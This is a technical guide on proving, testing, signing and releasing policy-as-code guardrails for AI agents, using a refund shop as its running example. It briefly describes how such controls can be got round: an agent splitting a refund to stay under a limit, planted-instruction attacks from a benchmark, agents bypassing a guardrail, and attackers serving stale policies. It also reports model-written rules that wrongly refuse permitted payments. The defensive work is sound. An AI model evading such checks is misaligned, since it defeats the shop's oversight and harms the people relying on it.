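An SMT solver, a program for formulas that mix logic with numbers, text and sets, searches for values that make this true or proves that none exist. This case is small enough to solve by hand. If the customer owns the order, the two formulas are identical, so they can't differ. If not, version 12 denies everything, which leaves:

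c ∧ ¬o ∧ p ∧ a ≤ 100,000

A solver could return this counterexample:

| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| Customer | 2088 |
| Order | 7731, owned by customer 1154 |
| Amount | −1 cent |
| Approval | yes |
| Fraud flag | false |

The owner mismatch reveals the developer's mistake. The odd amount reveals another: neither version sets a lower limit, so both would let the owner request a negative refund. Nobody thought of testing that, but a solver considers any value the constraints allow, however implausible.

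The reverse question, allow₁₂ ∧ ¬allow₁₃, has no solution, so version 13 allows everything that version 12 allowed. Once the developer puts brackets around the two alternatives after the owner check, neither question has a solution, so the versions are equivalent, as the developer intended.

In 2025, AWS released an open-source compiler that turns Cedar policies into such formulas. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) explains how the analysis works. The compiler translates each rule, including the cases where it produces an error. Another component combines the rules as Cedar's engine does. Further constraints rule out impossible data, such as a product category that contains itself. If the solver finds a solution, a last component converts it into a concrete request with the data needed to reproduce it.

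Torlak proved five analyses correct:

| Analysis | Use for the refund policy |
|---|---|
| Denies all | Find a permit that can never apply |
| Allows all | Find a policy that has lost its limits |
| Implies | Check that version 12 allows everything version 13 allows |
| Equivalent | Confirm that tidying up changed no verdict |
| Disjoint | Check that two permits never cover the same refund |

The documentation for Cedar's compiler also lists a check that a policy never ends in an error. This matters for a forbid rule that adds the refund to a running total, because a sum too large for Cedar's integers causes an error, which makes Cedar skip the rule.

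A demonstration tool built on these analyses checked eight example applications in at most seven seconds each, which is fast enough to run after every edit. It found redundant or overlapping rules in three of them.

### Requirements that outlast a version

Comparing versions is less helpful when the shop changes the policy on purpose. If version 14 raises the first limit to 250 euros, the solver will return an expected difference, such as 225 euros, which could hide an unintended one. The shop can exclude the intended change from the comparison, or check the new version against fixed requirements.

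Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, write such requirements as small policies of two kinds. A floor contains requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling limits what it may allow:

floor ⊆ allow₁₄ ⊆ ceiling

For the shop, the floor could require a policy to allow unflagged refunds of between one cent and 200 euros to the owner, so that a policy can't pass by refusing everything. The ceiling could allow only unflagged refunds of up to 1,000 euros to the owner, with approval required above 250. Version 13 fails the ceiling, which can be checked without comparing it with version 12.

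### What a proof leaves open

Torlak's proofs cover every request that fits the schema, assuming the solver is correct and all data the policy refers to exists. The proofs apply to the Lean version, but AWS's production service runs a Rust port. Daily differential tests compare the two, which makes errors in the port less likely but doesn't rule them out.

A proof about the refund policy also doesn't show that the request describes reality accurately. Suppose the tool's description gives the amount in cents but the payment service treats it as euros. The agent sends 20,000 to refund 200 euros, the policy correctly allows it, and the shop pays 20,000 euros. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) generates its Cedar schema automatically from tool definitions, so a mistake in a definition carries over into every check against the schema.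 The best protection is to send one small refund to a test account and compare the payment with the request.

Stale facts cause a similar gap. The solver can prove that no refund goes through when the request's fraud flag is set to true, but it can't prove that the flag is current.

The proof also covers only one request at a time, so five separate refunds of 200 euros would all satisfy it. A model checker can help by exploring the states a modelled system can reach through a series of steps. NIST's *Access Control Policy Tool*, a prototype begun in 2009, combines a model checker with automatically generated tests. Alternatively, if the engine receives the customer's running total as a fact, the shop only has to prove that no single refund can push that total over the limit, but the proof then depends on the total being up to date.

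Finally, the formal rule may not match what the shop intended. If both versions contain the "less than 500" mistake, comparing them will only show that they are equivalent.

### Errors in translating written policies

Companies increasingly use language models to turn policy documents into rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three ways this can fail: the model omits a clause, adds a rule the text doesn't support, or misstates a condition. The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as correct.

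The most lenient measure of a generated policy is whether it compiles. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) gave 485 access-control statements to a system that writes policies in Rego. The system accepted 389 statements, and 371 of the resulting policies compiled. It also generated tests for each policy. Of the compiled policies, 98.9% passed the tests that expect a denial, and 82.2% passed those that expect permission. The denial result is weak evidence because a policy that denies everything would also pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures on the permission tests to the tests rather than the policies. But the system bases both on the same reading of the text, so if it misreads the text, a wrong policy can still pass.

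A rule can compile and still be unusable. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a mid-sized open model extract rules from the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. Of the candidate rules, 29 of the 79 airline rules and 7 of the 53 retail rules had structural defects. One retail rule blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. In a separate extraction without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never work. Comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments was enough to find these defects. A larger commercial model made the same kinds of mistakes.

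Structural checks can't find a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. The model turned the sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in recorded runs that completed their task. Another rule blocked cabin upgrades that the airline policy permits. The researchers' hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the generated rules with them could not reveal it.

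Vatsa and colleagues used the strictest measure, under which a generated policy must allow exactly the same requests as a reference policy. For each of 200 cases, they compiled a structured specification into the reference policy and had a language model rewrite the specification as prose. Given the prose and the schema, GPT-6-Luna wrote an equivalent policy in 132 cases (66%). AutoCedar splits the text into single conditions, has a person or another model approve each one, computes floors and ceilings from them, and returns every counterexample to the model that writes the policy. With AutoCedar, GPT-6-Luna succeeded in 178 cases (89%).

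Prose written from a specification is probably clearer than a real policy document. Vatsa and colleagues also used requirements from three real documents, for which the model had to write its own schema. Direct generation correctly decided only 109 of the 253 requests its schemas could express, compared with 268 of 270 for AutoCedar. Nearly all of the direct method's errors came from one document, for which it had defined resources and actions too broadly to preserve important distinctions.

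Habib and colleagues report a lower error rate, but they measured it per sentence. Their system fills in a fixed template for each sentence, and ordinary code builds the policy from it. They judged 95.7% of 714 sentences faithfully translated, without knowing which of the compared systems had produced each translation. To find errors, the system turns each rule back into English and asks a model whether the original sentence states it. This check and a few simple rules sent 10.5% of sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors.

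Even small error rates add up over a long document. If errors are independent, a policy of 50 sentences has about an 11% chance of being entirely faithful. If a reviewer corrects every error the check catches, the chance rises to about 70%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no rate of errors in meaning below 10% in open-ended tasks.

Counting blocked actions can't replace these measures. Mondl and colleagues translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records and replayed recorded runs through it. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs that tried to change a record. Many of these blocks may be right, since the policy requires confirmation before each change. But a rule that forbids all changes would have blocked all 259, so the count shows only that the policy is strict.

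Someone who knows the intended policy therefore has to judge the result, preferably without reading code. Ravindran and Deochake recommend test scenarios written independently of the rules, and a solver can supply some of them. The shop has two models translate its refund rules separately, then uses the solver to find a request on which the translations disagree. The refund manager then only has to decide whether the shop should pay an approved 600-euro refund to someone who doesn't own the order. This method misses any misreading that both models share, so the manager should also write a few cases before seeing either translation.

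## Trying a new policy on recorded and live traffic

Suppose the shop wants to lower the limit for refunds without approval from 200 to 150 euros. A solver can prove that the change affects only unapproved refunds between 150.01 and 200 euros. It can't show how many customers ask for such refunds, or whether real requests contain every field that the new rule reads. The shop needs real traffic to find out. It can replay recorded tool calls through the new policy offline, or it can run the new policy in log-only mode, where the guardrail evaluates it on live calls and records the verdicts without enforcing them.

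### Replaying recorded calls

A replay builds on the recomputation test for decision records and can run on the same isolated machine.

1. Recompute the stored verdicts with the current policy, and set aside every record that doesn't match.
2. Run the new policy on the remaining records, with the facts and times stored in them.
3. List the calls whose verdict or deciding rule changed.
4. Ask someone who knows the intended rule to judge those calls.

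Without step 1, the shop could mistake a gap in its records for an effect of the new policy. When Sankar and colleagues replayed the journals of their guarded runs, LeanGuard reproduced all 7,720 original decisions.

Some guardrail products automate step 2, including ai-tool-guard, a library that wraps an agent's tools in policy checks. According to the library's *Simulation and Dry-Run*, the `simulate()` function takes a list of recorded calls, each with a tool name, arguments and optional user attributes. It passes them to the rule engine one at a time, in their original order, and returns a decision for each.

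This simulation runs only the rule engine, without approval handlers, rate limiters, injection detectors or output filters. If the live guardrail limits the agent to five refunds a minute, the simulation will still allow a sixth. It may also list a manipulated request as allowed when a detector would have stopped it. For a 600-euro refund, the simulation returns "approval required" but doesn't show whether an employee would have approved it.

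A recorded call in this format has no separate place for facts such as the fraud flag, so the shop would have to store the flag among the user's attributes.

One of the documentation's examples compares two policies by the difference in their number of denials, which can hide a serious mistake. If the new policy wrongly refuses ten clean refunds and wrongly pays ten flagged ones, the difference is zero, and the sample code prints "more permissive". The shop should compare the verdicts call by call instead.

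### Lowering the limit from 200 to 150 euros

In this invented example, the shop replays one month of traffic, which contains 3,000 refund calls for the owners of the orders.

| Recorded refund | Current verdict | New verdict | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 euros, no flag | allow | allow | 2,406 |
| 150.01 to 200 euros, no flag, no approval | allow | ask for approval | 214 |
| 150.01 to 200 euros, no flag, approved | allow | allow | 0 |
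| 200.01 to 1,000 euros, no flag, no approval | ask for approval | ask for approval | 176 |
| 200.01 to 1,000 euros, no flag, approved | allow | allow | 134 |
| Above 1,000 euros, no flag | deny | deny | 12 |
| Any amount, fraud flag | deny | deny | 58 |

The new rule is meant to send the refunds behind the 214 changed verdicts to a person, so these verdicts are not wrongful blocks. They make up only 7% of the calls, but they raise approval requests from 176 to 390. The refund team would get about seven more requests a day, and the shop can decide before the release whether it has enough staff to handle them.

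Before looking at the results, the shop should write down which calls it expects to change. Any other change probably comes from a mistake. Round amounts are common in real traffic, so a month of records is likely to expose an error such as "less than 150" where the rule should say "at most 150".

The row with no calls is a gap in the evidence. Under the current policy, nobody asks for approval of a 180-euro refund, so the recording has no such refund with an approval. The replay would not show whether the new rule mishandles that combination. The shop has to add invented requests for every path that nobody has a reason to use under the current policy.

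### What 3,000 calls without a wrongful block prove

Suppose the refund manager reviews all 460 calls that the new policy would stop and agrees with every block, so the replay contains no wrongful ones. By the 3/*n* rule from the outage tests, wrongful blocks affect at most about 0.1% of calls, with 95% confidence, if the calls are independent. (The rule approximates the share *p* that solves (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05.) At 100 refunds a day, that could still mean an average of one wrongful block every ten days. A single wrongful block in the replay would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

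The same replay measures missed violations much less precisely, because forbidden calls are rare in ordinary traffic. The new policy refused all 58 refunds on flagged orders, but with so few cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Both bounds assume independent calls, but calls from one conversation aren't independent. They share a customer, an order and a fraud flag, and an agent often repeats a call that has failed. In one of Sankar and colleagues' test conditions, the guardrail returned only a notice that the call had not run, and a small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions. One faulty rule would cause several wrongful blocks in such a conversation, while a conversation that the rule doesn't affect would add several successes at once.

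A standard correction estimates how many independent calls the sample is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of calls per conversation and ρ is the correlation between results within a conversation. If the 3,000 calls come from 1,000 conversations of three calls each and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to 1,500 independent calls, and the bound rises to 0.2%. If calls in the same conversation always have the same result, they are equivalent to only 1,000 independent calls, and the bound is 0.3%.

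The shop usually doesn't know ρ, so it is safer to count how many conversations contain at least one wrongful block. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether an agent has got worse after a change, also treats the whole run as the unit. Its guarantees for stored recordings assume that complete runs are independent samples of normal use. That assumption can fail if a batch of broken kettles produces fifty similar conversations in a week, or if the recordings come from October and so contain no Christmas returns.

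### Running the new policy in log-only mode

Replay can't evaluate a rule that needs a fact the shop never recorded. Suppose the new policy also considers how many refunds a customer received in the past year. The old policy didn't use that number, so the old decision records don't contain it. In log-only mode, the guardrail can collect it from the live database:

1. The enforcement point collects the facts for both policies and sends the call to both.
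2. It carries out the current policy's verdict without waiting for the new policy.
3. It stores both verdicts, along with any errors from the new policy and the time it took.
4. A script lists the differences every day.

Live traffic also exposes missing fields, values in the wrong format and slow lookups that may not appear in a recording. The new policy should run in a separate process, so that a crash there can't delay or block a refund.

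In log-only mode, the agent never sees the new policy's refusals, and no employee gets its approval requests. If the shop has no enforced policy yet, this mode gives it no protection, because the shop still pays every forbidden refund and only records it.

A "dry run" can be confused with a log-only mode, which lets tools run. In ai-tool-guard's global dry-run mode, the policy runs and produces decision records, but the tools don't run. Each tool call returns a placeholder containing the tool's name and arguments. An agent that looks up an order would get no order back, so the shop can't use this mode with real customers. A buyer can identify a log-only mode by sending a forbidden refund through a test account. The payment should appear, and the record should contain the verdict "deny".

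Rules that depend on earlier payments need extra care. Suppose the new policy limits each customer to 300 euros in refunds a day, and one customer receives three refunds under the current policy.

| Refund | Paid so far | Verdict based on payments made | Paid so far if the new rule had applied | Verdict based on that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 euros | 0 | allow | 0 | allow |
| 150 euros | 200 | deny | 200 | deny |
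| 100 euros | 350 | deny | 200 | allow |

Log-only mode uses the real payments, so it reports two refusals, although an enforced rule would have refused only one of these calls. In both log-only mode and replay, the new policy therefore needs its own running total that leaves out the refunds it would have stopped.

Some evidence from robotics indicates how many of a new version's faults isolated testing can miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested upgrades to software components of a simulated robot. Each new version ran first in a sandbox and then in shadow mode, alongside the active version. The sandbox caught 60% of the detected regressions and shadow mode caught the other 40%. Averaged over five repetitions, shadow mode revealed 8 cases of unstable retries, none of which had appeared in the sandbox. It also found 17 cases of behaviour drifting towards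 policy limits, beyond the 24 found in the sandbox.

These were component upgrades, not policy changes, and everything was simulated, including the "live" conditions. The 40% also depends on how realistic the sandbox was, since a more realistic one would have left less to find in the next stage. The result supports testing under realistic timing, but the shop can't use it to estimate how many policy mistakes log-only mode will catch.

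### After a refusal, the recording no longer applies

Both methods evaluate calls that the agent made under the old policy. In one recorded conversation, the agent refunds 180 euros, emails the customer that the money is on its way, and closes the case. Under the new policy, the guardrail would hold the refund for approval. The agent might then wait, offer 150 euros, or split the refund into payments of 100 and 80 euros. It should not send the same email, so the new policy's verdict on that email is of little use.

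Splitting the refund is the most worrying possibility, because each part would satisfy the new limit. The recording is unlikely to contain an example, because the agent had no reason to split a 180-euro refund while the limit was 200 euros.

A replay is therefore reliable only up to the first changed verdict in each conversation, and only if the agent would have made the same calls until then. Sankar and colleagues used this cut-off on DTap, a benchmark of attempts to manipulate agents with planted or direct instructions. They compared pairs of runs, with and without LeanGuard, that started from the same state and used the most deterministic model setting. Only 82.8% of the pairs still matched exactly up to the first call that LeanGuard would stop, and they counted only those pairs.

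In these pairs, LeanGuard would have stopped a call in 72.6% of the attack runs and 76.2% of the harmless ones. It would have stopped calls in so many harmless runs because the setup granted only read access, so ordinary bookings and emails were unauthorized. Counting predicted refusals only in the attack runs would have made the policy look promising.

### Predicted and actual refusals in LeanGuard

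Sankar and colleagues also replayed 1,390 unguarded runs on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The next table compares the rule violations found in that replay with LeanGuard's live refusals. The live figures come from two sets of guarded runs, each as large as the unguarded set. They include the 164 refusals based only on the two stricter rules, which the replay left out. A single violation or refusal can have several causes.

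| Cause | Violations found in the replay | Of these, calls that took effect | Live refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool or its arguments are invalid for this agent | 312 | 0 | 551 |
| The order or account is in the wrong state | 36 | 14 | 157 |
| A required earlier step is missing, or the order of steps is wrong | 187 | 17 | 411 |
| Authority or the customer's consent is missing | 13 | 0 | 572 |
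| The policy rules the action out | 40 | 3 | 313 |
| LeanGuard's own connection to the benchmark failed | – | – | 72 |

At least 33 forbidden calls changed data, in 28 of the unguarded runs. The column adds up to 34 because one call had two causes. The largest group of violations did no harm, because an invalid call changes nothing even without a guardrail. In a report to the shop's management, the 33 calls matter far more than the several hundred rule violations.

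The replay found 13 problems with authority or consent, compared with 572 live refusals, and the gap is still large after halving the live figure. One reason is that the unguarded runs contain no consent records, so the replay could not check consent, whereas 338 of the live refusals were for changes the customer had not confirmed. But 268 of the live refusals concerned something that didn't belong to the customer, and checking ownership needs no consent record. The agents' behaviour after a refusal may explain part of the remaining gap.

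That behaviour depends even on the wording of the refusal. In one set of guarded runs, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, which used the same tasks and policy, it also received the violated rule and a hint. With this extra information, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that the agent later completed correctly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Nobody could have predicted either change from recordings of unguarded runs.

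Sankar and colleagues also used replay to search for a permitted alternative to each denied call. Of 1,613 policy denials, 252 were due to argument values, and the program found a permitted change for 88 of them, usually sending a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so the experiment didn't test whether they would accept them. A similar search could suggest reducing the shop's 180-euro refund to 150 euros. The policy would allow that, but the customer would be 30 euros short.

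### Running the agent again with recorded responses

The shop can learn more about the agent's reaction by rerunning the agent and taking only its surroundings from the recording. The simplest version returns the recorded tool responses in their original order. Song (2026) explains in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* why this breaks easily. If the agent looked up the order first in the recording but looks up the customer first in the new run, the customer lookup returns the order's data, and the test fails for no good reason.

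Song instead proposes replacing each tool with a stand-in that finds the recorded response by the call's arguments and the current state of the session, so the order of the two lookups no longer matters. The stand-ins must also reproduce missing fields and errors as they occurred, so the shop shouldn't add a fraud flag to a response that lacked one. Song acknowledges that the recorded responses become invalid once the agent departs from the recorded path. For example, if the agent proposes 150 euros instead of 180, no recorded payment matches. The paper has no measurements of how often this happens.

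The problem predates language models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes workflow engines that reconstruct a process from its recorded history after a crash. A changed loop order or a new clock reading can make the program take a path that isn't in the history, so developers have to mark explicitly where a new version begins.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), a testing tool for agents, records every model call, tool call and routing decision. Developers then choose which steps to run again with new code, and the other steps return their recorded results. To test a corrected refund tool, for example, Chronicle runs the new tool on the model's recorded request and then runs the model step that follows.

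Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents, including one where the agent entered an order number as the refund amount. For all six, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on both the corrected code and a harmless edit. A comparison test that returned recorded results at every step failed on all three versions, because the corrected tool never ran.

They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. Chronicle's tests detected 51, and the comparison test detected none. Of the 141 changes that Chronicle's tests did not detect, 110 did not affect the decision for the recorded input, and none let the recorded unsafe action through.

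Chronicle raises an error if a step that should return recorded results runs more or fewer times than in the recording. This is useful when a refusal leads to an extra tool call, because the test stops instead of continuing with the wrong data. Chronicle does not detect a change in the order of steps if the counts stay the same. Chawla and Koul built the incidents and tests themselves and replaced the model with fixed responses, so their results don't show how a real agent reacts to a refusal.

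*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a "mock" replay that runs a real model on recorded tool outputs. It is meant for testing a new model or prompt on old incidents, and it compares the model's conclusions at each step and at the end with those from the original run. Vispute and Kadam describe a planned test on 50 incidents but report no results.

Their example agent diagnoses database failures, mostly by reading data. Recorded outputs stay useful even if the agent's reasoning changes, because reading a log doesn't alter it. But a refund changes the order's state, so a later lookup in the recording shows 180 euros as refunded. If the new policy refuses the refund, that lookup result is false, and the model would be reacting to a payment that was never made.

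| Method | What runs again | What comes from the recording | Where it stops being reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of tool calls | The policy | Requests and facts | After the first changed verdict in a conversation |
| Stand-ins matched on arguments | The agent | Tool responses | At the first call without a matching response |
| Chronicle | Selected steps | Results of all other steps | When a recorded result no longer fits the new situation |
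| Mock replay | The model | Tool outputs | At the first output that a changed action would have altered |

### Which questions need new runs

Bhardwaj separates tests that can use stored recordings from tests that need the agent to run again. Checking recorded behaviour against written requirements needs no new runs, and neither does measuring which tools and paths the recordings cover. A violation found in a recording is real because the agent did produce it. Detecting whether a new version performs worse does need new runs, but using the old version's recordings as the baseline cuts the number of runs roughly in half.

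Bhardwaj also lists tests that compare related inputs, such as two versions of a request that should lead to the same result. Those tests work offline only if the recordings contain the agent's response to both versions. The advertised saving of 100% therefore applies to only some questions. A team can use recordings to check whether any recorded refund violates the new limit, but not to find out whether the agent will split refunds to stay below it.

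To answer that question, the shop can use the 214 conversations whose verdict changed. It restores a test copy of its system to the moment before each refund, gives the agent the conversation so far, and enforces the new policy. A language model plays the customer, as in τ²-bench. The shop should run each conversation several times, since the agent won't always react the same way.

| What the agent does after the refusal | What the shop should do |
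|---|---|
| Asks for approval and tells the customer about the wait | Check that the approved refund then goes through |
| Offers 150 euros | Check whether the customer is entitled to the full 180 |
| Splits the refund | Add a limit on the customer's running total |
| Repeats the same call | Return a clearer reason code |
| Says that the money is on its way | Correct the agent's instructions, since no tool call is involved |

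The shop should also run the old policy in the same test system. If it compared simulated customers under the new policy with real customers under the old one, it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the policy or from the simulation.

Simulated customers may be more patient than real ones, so the shop still needs to check the forecast when it begins a staged release. The replay predicted about seven more approval requests a day across all refund traffic. If the new policy applies to a tenth of that traffic and produces three more requests a day instead of about 0.7, either the traffic has changed or the agent is responding to refusals in a way the tests missed.

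## How policy versions are signed, released and withdrawn

The shop has seen how a limit of 150 euros would affect its recorded refunds and wants to enforce it. It adds the new limit to the corrected version 13, while every rule engine still runs version 12 with the old limit of 200 euros. Version 12 allows a 180-euro refund to the owner of a clean order, while version 13 requires approval, so such a refund shows which version an engine is running.

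| Step | What the shop checks | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The change has an author and a purpose | The changed lines in version control |
| Review | Tests pass, and the solver finds differences only between 150.01 and 200 euros | A second employee's approval of this exact text |
| Build | A rebuild from the approved text produces the same files | A build log that links the text to the files |
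| Content hash | The files still match their fingerprints | The fingerprints |
| Signature | The signer has authority over refund rules | The signature and the name of the key's owner |
| Test environment | An engine accepts the signed package and judges the test refunds correctly | The engine's status report and the test results |
| A tenth of customers | Refusals, approval requests and errors stay close to the forecast | Decision records that name version 13 |
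| Everywhere | Every engine reports version 13 | A list of engines with activation times |
| Return to version 12 | Every engine allows the 180-euro test refund again | A new release entry with the reason |

The approval has to refer to the exact text. If the developer changes one line after the review, the hash changes and the shop needs a new approval.

An auditor may later ask for proof of four different things:

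| Claim | Suitable evidence | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The right people approved version 13 | Their signatures on its hash | A hijacked build server signs a policy that nobody reviewed |
| Version 13 arrived unaltered | A signature that the engine verifies | Someone raises the limit on the download server |
| Version 13 is current | Signed version numbers and expiry dates | An intruder serves version 12, whose signature is still valid |
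| Version 13 is what ran | A signed statement from the hardware | A modified engine reports version 13 but applies other rules |

### Signed bundles in Open Policy Agent

If the shop keeps the same rules in Rego, the language that Open Policy Agent evaluates, the engine can download them as a bundle, a compressed archive of policy and data files. The bundle can include a manifest with a revision, a label for that version of the policy. The sample manifest in Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* uses a commit ID from version control as the revision, so a reader can find the exact source text. But the build process writes that label and could write the wrong one, so a reviewer who wants certainty has to rebuild the bundle from the source and compare the files.

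A signed bundle contains one more file, which lists the other files with their hashes and carries a signature over the list. The engine gets the matching public key separately, through its own configuration. After a download, it does the following:

1. It verifies the signature on the list.
2. It checks that the bundle contains exactly the listed files.
3. It hashes each file and compares the result with the list.

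If everything matches, the engine activates the new bundle without restarting. Otherwise it keeps the old one and reports the failure in its status and error log. The shop has to watch those reports, because an engine that rejects version 13 will keep answering normally under version 12.

These checks depend on the engine's configuration. An engine with no configured key activates unsigned bundles without checking them, so a single badly configured engine can let in a forged policy. The testing commands `opa test` and `opa eval` don't verify signatures either, so the test environment needs a running engine with the same key settings as the live ones.

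Open Policy Agent currently accepts only one signature per bundle. If the shop wants two people to approve each release, it has to enforce that before signing.

Data needs as much protection as rules. Open Policy Agent can send small changes to data as "delta bundles", which don't support signatures. If the 150-euro limit is in a data file, an unsigned update could change it. A delta bundle with an empty list of changes deletes all the data. A rule that refuses refunds for orders on a flagged list would then treat every order as unflagged.

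The engine can also save the active bundle to disk. If it restarts while the download server is unreachable, it tries to load that copy so that refunds can continue. The copy may be out of date if the engine has been off for a while, and it doesn't include changes from delta bundles.

The documented checks don't compare the new revision with the previous one or look for an expiry date. The signature can include the time of signing, which the engine ignores. An old bundle with a valid signature can therefore replace a newer one.

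### Protection against old and frozen versions

An intruder who controls the download server but has no signing key can't alter version 13, but can serve version 12 again and collect 180-euro refunds without approval. They can also withhold every future release, including one that fixes a flaw they are exploiting.

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for secure software updates that covers both attacks. Its signatures apply to metadata, which describes the released files. Four roles sign different parts of it:

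| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of the released files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all targets metadata | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the latest snapshot | Online, because an automatic process signs often |

A TUF client stores the version numbers it has accepted and rejects lower ones, which prevents the return to version 12. It also rejects expired metadata. If the shop signs a new timestamp every hour and each one is valid for 24 hours, an intruder can keep an engine on an old policy for at most a day before the client detects the problem.

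Each role can require several signatures. The shop could demand two out of three named employees for the targets role, so a hijacked build server couldn't release a policy by itself. The signatures are also evidence of approval, as long as each key belongs to a known person. To replace a stolen key, the root role issues a new key list. If the root keys change, the list needs enough signatures from both the old and the new root keys. A client that was offline for several changes works through the lists one at a time.

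One drawback of expiry dates is that if the job that signs timestamps breaks on a Friday evening, every engine will have expired metadata by Saturday night. TUF leaves the response to the application. For refunds, the engine could keep its current policy and alert someone. If a second deadline passes, the enforcement point could start holding refunds for human review.

*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls these regular signatures by far the most controversial part of the design because they address a narrow threat. An organization with three engines on its own network might get most of the benefit from an alert when an engine reports an old revision. Regular signatures are more useful when engines run at many sites or download through someone else's servers.

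The protection against old versions also applies when the shop itself returns to version 12. The shop can't offer the old metadata again, because clients would treat that as an attack. It has to publish new metadata, with a higher number, that points to the old file. The shop should therefore number releases separately from policies: release 41 contains version 12, release 42 contains version 13, and release 43 contains version 12 again. The policy file in release 43 can be identical to the one in release 41, so the earlier tests remain valid.

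The shop can combine TUF with Open Policy Agent by having a TUF client download and check the bundle before the engine loads it. Open Policy Agent's standard checks don't include TUF's rules, and TUF doesn't evaluate policies.

### Proof of what ran

The engine writes the policy version into the decision record, so a modified engine could record a false version. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which someone using another developer's agent can't tell whether the advertised guardrail ran.

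Their system runs the agent and the guardrail in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the hardware or cloud platform protects from interference. When the program containing the guardrail loads, the environment computes its hash, *m*. For each answer, it signs a document with *m* and a second hash:

d = Hash(x, r)

Here *x* is the user's input and *r* is the response. The guardrail's code is public, so the user can compute the expected *m*, compare both hashes and verify the platform's signature. The agent's own instructions stay private.

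In March 2026, the researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS. Verification failed, as it should, in all 10 trials with a changed line of guardrail code, all 100 with a changed byte in the signed document, and all 100 with a changed response. Any change to a hash's input changes its output, so these trials mainly confirm that the implementation works.

The guardrail checks and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. The paper gives an average of 34%, but the four increases it lists average 30%. Signing each document added about 100 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, because the protected area has to keep all its software in memory. Running one machine all month would cost about $130 more, a negligible amount for most companies.

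Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the result as proof of safety. Their content filter found only 54% of unsafe texts, and the filter's mistakes would also come with a valid document. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and search for inputs that fool it. An agent that can run commands inside the protected area might bypass the guardrail. Users also have to trust AWS to measure the program correctly.

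The environment measures the program when it loads, but Open Policy Agent replaces policies while the engine is running, so the refund shop's *m* would identify the engine but not version 13 of the policy. The shop could build the policy into the measured program, which would change *m* with every release, or have the program add the policy bundle's hash to each signed document. An auditor checking the rules would also need to see them, preferably without the shop publishing its fraud limits.

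An organization that runs its own engines and trusts its administrators gains little from these measures. They are more valuable when an outside company operates the guardrail or an auditor has reason to doubt the organization's records.

### Two worldwide releases that failed

Signatures don't protect against mistakes in a genuine policy. Two well-documented failures show what can happen when a company sends a faulty file everywhere at once. In both cases the file was configuration, as a policy is, though neither case involved AI agents.

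On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, which sells security software for company computers, released new detection rules, one of which tested a 21st input field. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the installed software supplied only 20 fields, so it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The program that validated the rules before release expected 21 fields and approved them. Earlier tests had missed the fault because the rules they used accepted any value in the 21st field.

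Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair computers that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that the recommended workaround had to be applied to each computer by hand unless an administrator could automate it. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

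CrowdStrike already released its software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that detection rules took a faster route without those stages. The company has since added stages for the rules, with waiting times in between. An organization can make the same mistake if it releases new agent software carefully but treats a policy edit as a mere settings change.

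Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, reports that on 18 November a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file that its bot detector reads. The file exceeded the detector's limit of 200 entries, and the software that routes traffic failed. Cloudflare generated this file every five minutes and sent it to all its machines. For a while, good and bad copies alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing, and staff suspected an attack.

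| Phase of the Cloudflare outage | Duration |
|---|---|
| First customer errors until an automatic test detected them | 3 minutes |
| Until the team focused on restoring an earlier file | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| Until it had stopped new files and tested the earlier one | 47 minutes |
| Until the earlier file was in place worldwide | 6 minutes |
| Until the last service had recovered | 2 hours 36 minutes |

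Distribution took only six minutes, so sending the old file faster would have saved little time. A rule that restores the previous version whenever errors rise after a release could have saved much more, because nobody would have had to find the cause first.

Cloudflare had built such a system by spring 2026. It packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if the network's condition worsens. Machines that can't read a new file keep the last good one. Cloudflare says the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

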